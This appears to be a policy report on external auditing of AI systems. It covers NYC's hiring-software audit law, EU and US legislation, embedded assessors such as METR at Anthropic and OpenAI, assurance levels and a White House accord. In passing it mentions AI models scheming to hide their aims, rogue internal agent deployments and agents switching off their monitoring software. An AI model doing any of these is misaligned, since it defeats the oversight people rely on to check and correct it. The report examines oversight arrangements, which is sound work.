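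### When silence is cheaper

Publishing a bad result can cost an employer more than publishing nothing. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation. If the employer has a 2% chance of paying the full year's fine, its expected cost is about $11,000. If publishing a low impact ratio carries a 2% chance of a $2 million discrimination case, the expected cost is $40,000. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

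The chance of a fine has been low. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's examination of enforcement, published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, though these are not proven violations. The review also missed employers that had published nothing.

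DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by a consultancy that sells these audits. DCWP declined to set up a process for finding offenders when no one has complained. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the agency's enforcement in general to become more aggressive, which makes cases about hiring software more likely but isn't evidence of any.

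### Where Europe requires an outsider

Other lawmakers have made different choices about when a company needs an outside assessor and who may do the work.

| Rule | Status | When it calls for an outside assessor | Who may assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | An employer uses hiring software that it considers covered | Anyone without a financial stake |
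| EU AI Act, most listed uses, including hiring | Applies from December 2027 | Never; the provider assesses itself | The provider |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | Applies from December 2027 | The provider hasn't fully applied approved standards | A certifier designated by a national government |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary; published July 2025 | A model may pose systemic risk, with exceptions | A qualified independent evaluator |
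| Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668 | Bills from 2025 | Every year, for large developers | An auditor the developer hires |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill from July 2026 | Duties depend on the developer's size | A licensed evaluator |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated in Congress in 2026 | Periodically, for leading developers | Any evaluator that registers |

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk but lets the software's provider check compliance without an outside assessor. The same applies to most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring and the ranking of emergency patients. The provider examines its own quality management and technical documents, then declares that the system meets the requirements.

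*AI Audits*, a 2025 memo comparing European and American rules, notes that the Act explicitly requires third-party audits only for high-risk systems. Even among those, the requirement applies mainly to two kinds. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside certifier unless the provider has fully applied approved European standards. AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices, goes through the existing process. A hospital's diagnostic software would therefore usually need a certifier of the kind that missed the fraud at PIP, while a telephone agent that only books appointments probably wouldn't need one.

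The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and EU lawmakers agreed on them in 2026, moving the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply until the technical standards were ready. Critics replied that people would go without the rules' protection for longer.

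Separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act doesn't require an outside audit of these models, but the code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Under the code, developers of models with systemic risk should report the results of independent evaluations and security reviews, or explain why there are none. Evaluators should be qualified, have adequate access and work without interference. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

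### State bills that lost their audits

California and New York State considered requiring audits for developers of the most advanced models, then dropped the idea. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025. New York also removed the audit requirement from its RAISE Act. Both laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to *AI Audits*, dropping the audits made the bills easier to pass and reduced the risk to trade secrets. But neither law requires anyone outside a company to confirm that it follows its own plan.

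Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668 kept the requirement, though both were still bills when the memo appeared in September 2025. Each year, a large developer would have to hire an auditor, give the auditor all the material it reasonably needed, and publish the full report within 90 days with limited redactions. The state's attorney general could see the unredacted version and seek penalties of up to $1 million. These terms would fix two faults of Local Law 144, because the company that builds the model would have to provide the data and a fine could hurt it more than embarrassment would.

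The Illinois and Michigan bills would have auditors judge developers mainly against the developers' own safety plans, so a developer with a weak plan could pass easily. The bills partly address this by requiring auditors to identify passages in the plan that are too unclear to show whether the developer complied, so a vague plan would at least draw criticism in a public report.

California's SB 813, another bill from 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Supporters argued that specialised bodies could keep up with the technology better than legislators. Critics feared that developers would get this legal protection by choosing the most lenient body. The bill didn't become law that year.

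### Licensed evaluators or registered ones

Two federal proposals would make outside evaluation compulsory, whereas the White House accord is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Obernolte said it would give developers clear rules and protect Americans from catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill was still far from becoming law in mid-September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

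In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress as a rival to the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and require only that they register with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

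That payment rule leaves the main incentive to be lenient in place, because a lenient evaluator could still expect more repeat business. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that under the draft, evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The evidence from Chile's car inspections supports his prediction.

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that licensing gives the government power over evaluators, and through them over developers. An administration hostile to one company could refuse to license the evaluators that know that company's models best. Hashim thinks the executive branch's treatment of Anthropic explains much of the draft. Licensing could also slow a field with few qualified evaluators. But if the government also inspected evaluators' files, licensing would let it exclude an evaluator that invents results,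 which registration alone wouldn't do.

The proposals' critics also care about what happens after an evaluator finds a danger. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk covered by the bill. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of allowing the model. A court's involvement would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but at these thresholds many serious findings would have no legal consequence, much as a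 low impact ratio has none in New York City.

Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies", and Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on AI that automates AI research. Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though Anthropic has said it will revise its wording on this. The leaked draft would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. New York City needed two rounds of rule-making before its law took effect, and the final rules still let employers exempt themselves. If a federal law based on Anthropic's draft had a similar gap in its rules for evaluators, only Congress could close it.

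## Outside assessors at the leading AI companies

A supplier's SOC 2 report on a hospital's AI telephone agent can leave out the company that made the underlying language model. No American law yet requires that company to let an auditor in. But in autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to have outside assessors work inside their companies. Six companies also promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December.

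### Who examines the leading models

Outsiders have tested *frontier* models, the most capable of their time, before release since GPT-4 in 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named its outside testers for o3 as the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The testers received versions saved during training as well as release candidates. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams used their own methods to test GPT-5 for dangers including hacking ability, help with laboratory biology and "scheming", in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it.

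| Assessor | What it mainly examines | Legal form | Money and other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Whether models can act autonomously or escape control; how far AI speeds up AI research | Non-profit | No fees for assessments; accepts free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | Public benefit corporation, formerly a non-profit project | Sells tests and software for monitoring agents |
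| Transluce | How models behave and why, using tools it publishes | Non-profit | Mostly philanthropic funding |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it works | For-profit start-up | Sells its methods; Anthropic is an investor |
| Irregular | Hacking ability and resistance to attack | For-profit start-up | Developers are its customers |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Listed company | Anthropic pays it; it also installs developers' products for clients |
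| UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mainly dangers to national security, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons | Government bodies | Public funding; developers grant access voluntarily |

OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers and has said that no payment depends on the result. Some testers decline the money. Those that accept it can still hope that a satisfied developer will give them more work.

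METR is stricter than most outside assessors about not taking developers' money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization takes no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access and free model usage. Donations fund METR's work, but it can't accept any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

METR depends on developers for access. It lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR produced the other three without the developer's involvement, and they covered Chinese models that anyone can download. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped giving it access, METR could still test their released products, but it would see much less.

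Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new assessors, has a different kind of conflict because Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, is one of Goodfire's investors. That could make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient, and it gives OpenAI an extra reason to limit what Goodfire sees.

Accenture's ties to Anthropic are the closest. In September 2026 the two companies announced a partnership in which Faculty will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying its evaluator while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better.

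Under the test of independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably passes. If a tenth of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, at $20 million a year, it would make up about 0.03% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But that money would matter a great deal to Faculty, which had about 400 staff when Accenture announced that it was buying the business. Accenture also agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its people on Claude, Anthropic's model, and a damaging report from Faculty would make Claude harder to sell.

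Government institutes need developers' cooperation, even though they don't need them as customers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which agencies would see advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month's access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The framework for these reviews is voluntary, and in September it was still confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump to publish it. Until it is public, a hospital can't tell what a government review of the model behind its AI agent covered.

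### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded* assessor works inside the developer, with access similar to an employee's. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had Anthropic's equipment, a workspace in its offices and nearly the same access to its internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. OpenAI's November announcement, "Our first phase of embedded assessments", named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

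| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Less than METR's | Embedded, for the agreed work |
| Scope | Risk assessments of the company as well as its models | Varies; Accenture's includes models, alignment and safeguards | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Veto over conclusions | No | More limited rights to publish than METR's | No; assessors publish independently |
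| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | Anthropic has more control than over METR | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | Anthropic checks the draft for redactions first | Depends on the agreement | OpenAI can request one |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Limited | Assessors publish their results |

The two sets of terms differ most in scope. METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a problem from one team to another, at least in principle. An assessor at OpenAI might have no right to pursue a worrying finding outside its agreed subject. But OpenAI has four assessors with different methods, and one may notice what another misses.

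Access to documents is less useful to assessors if employees are afraid to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, about a month before its announcement, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

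Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Even if OpenAI's account is right, an employee who reads about the case may hesitate to answer an assessor's questions. Written rules on what staff may tell an assessor, with protection for those who follow them, would reduce that hesitation and make real breaches easier to identify.

### A verdict without most of its evidence

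*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report with this deeper access, appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research affects safety because it leaves less time to study one model before the next arrives. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI use in research accounted for most of the acceleration.

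In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. METR read a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its own estimate, so an outsider with only the public version couldn't have found fault with it.

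The public still can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they rested on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic explained that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. That is a commercial reason to withhold it, and also a safety reason for anyone who thinks the industry is moving too fast. The redactions still have a drawback, because METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

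Outside assessment doesn't always involve this much redaction. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study "rogue deployments", in which AI agents inside a developer operate without its knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about research speed is probably more sensitive, since it describes what gives a developer its lead.

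In late November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, the company's head for the UK and Ireland refused to supply the unredacted report (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's findings, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

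The UK AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic and could read the full report in confidence, then publish whether it agreed. This would be a middle course between publishing the whole report and showing it only to METR. It would be a form of the repeat measurement that worked in Gujarat, with much less risk of helping a competitor than full publication.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for comparing such arrangements. At each higher level, the assessor sees more and takes less on trust, and so can state a conclusion with more confidence.

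A developer might claim that the AI agents it uses internally can't switch off the software that monitors them. At AAL-1, an assessor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the developer provides. The assessor could conclude that the claim held when it tested that system, assuming the developer's information was accurate.

At AAL-2, the assessor gets more access to internal information and looks at the organisation as well as the system. It might compare the developer's account with logs and interview the engineers. It could then conclude that the company uses the monitoring it describes and that staff don't routinely turn it off.

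AAL-3 would need continuing access and stronger checks on whether the developer had left anything out. The assessor could then say that the monitoring still works as the developer changes its models, while relying much less on the developer's honesty. AAL-4 is for cases where the assessor must assume that the developer may be trying to deceive it. AAL-4 conclusions should be reliable enough for a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

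Nobody could deliver the top two levels when the paper appeared in January 2026. To rule out deception about the agents, an assessor would have to know it had found every copy running on the company's computers, including any the company wanted to hide. It would also need to inspect them without creating a new way to steal them. The tools for this weren't ready, and there were too few qualified assessors to watch several developers continuously. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

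Most testing before release reaches AAL-1 at best. METR's work at Anthropic in October seems closer to AAL-2, at least on research speed, because METR examined internal data and the company's practices. OpenAI's assessors might reach AAL-2 on the agreed subjects, but four separate assessments could leave gaps that nobody examines. Neither arrangement is close to AAL-3. In a 2025 review of another Anthropic risk report, METR said it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game them. Giving assessors an employee's access makes gaming harder, but Anthropic's employees don't see everything.

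The levels describe how confident the assessor can be. A member of the public who reads a heavily redacted report has less information to judge by, whatever level the assessor reached.

The paper's many co-authors include the two from AIUC and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know from experience what developers withhold. Their employers would also gain work and influence if developers adopted the recommendations. The field is small enough that people move between these organizations. Rajiv Dattani, one of the two from AIUC, was previously METR's chief operating officer.

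### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

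1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
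4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Listed companies have a similar structure for their accounts, with internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The accord omits the parts that give that structure legal force, as it has no equivalent of the PCAOB, no licensing and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Under the text, the measures could later become law.

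The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
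| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying |

A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and it would write those standards itself. An auditor could help by pointing out that a draft standard is too vague to test, but an auditor that drafted the standard would later be judging its own work.

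The pledges remain voluntary, and the accord doesn't say when the auditors must finish. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, meet the deadline and receive its first report two years later. The accord also sets no consequence for a company that misses a date or ignores a finding. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, as it did when TRUSTe skipped reviews it had promised, but a promise with so few details would be hard to enforce.

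### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord asks for an "auditor or evaluator", which could mean an accounting firm, a non-profit such as METR or a consultancy that installs the developer's products. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One developer might hire a firm that helped design its controls, and might agree a scope with that firm that leaves out the worst risks. Customers might then take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

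Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and outside review of the assessors' own work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a competing assessor, also asks for rules in his commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He is open about the commercial benefit, which is that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

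Their self-interest doesn't make the criticism wrong, but it does affect which rules to choose. Requiring accreditation under existing management-system standards would admit Schellman and might exclude METR, although METR knows far more about testing frontier models. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. A rule could require assessment teams to have both kinds of skill without specifying which organisations they come from. It could also require disclosures that any assessor can already make, such as who paid for the assessment, what the developer excluded from it and what else the assessor sells the developer.

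Two of the six signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already named outside assessors. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and had begun talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI has named four assessors. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot, but it has ended and was not a continuing audit. The published deadlines don't specify whether existing evaluators count or each company must appoint a new one.

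### Access and independence

Supporters of embedding argue that an assessor who can see what employees see is more useful than a fully independent one with nothing to examine. The gap between Anthropic's public and private statements on research speed is good evidence for this, because an accounting firm with no ties to Anthropic and access only to its published reports would have missed it.

Access also doesn't seem to have stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access later the same year. But neither that finding nor the one on research speed blocked a product, so they don't show how Anthropic would react to one that did.

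Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

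Both sides can find support in banking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors can demand records by law, and a bank can't end their access if it dislikes a report. Even so, many became too close to the banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, and quoted one employee as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." METR's staff face a greater risk of this because they lack the supervisors' legal powers.

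Brundage and colleagues draw a similar warning from the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes killed 346 people. They cite it as a case of too much self-certification and commercial influence over safety. American regulators had let Boeing employees do much of the certification on their behalf. These employees had excellent access and technical knowledge, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. METR's staff are better placed in that respect, because Anthropic doesn't employ them.

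Staffing is easier to fix than dependence. Six people can't examine every danger at a company that trains several models a year, and access doesn't make up for missing expertise. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' skills and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also let a second assessor check whether the first had become too lenient.

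On the evidence so far, embedding assessors has given the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had, and the main danger is that a developer will withdraw access when a finding hurts the company. A contract could make that harder by guaranteeing access for two years, allowing the developer to end it early only for a serious breach such as leaking secrets, and having someone outside the company decide whether a breach occurred. The assessor could rotate its staff to keep them from getting too close to the developer, and publish the date and stated reason if a developer ended the arrangement. The developer could still break the contract, but customers, insurers and regulators would know that it had.
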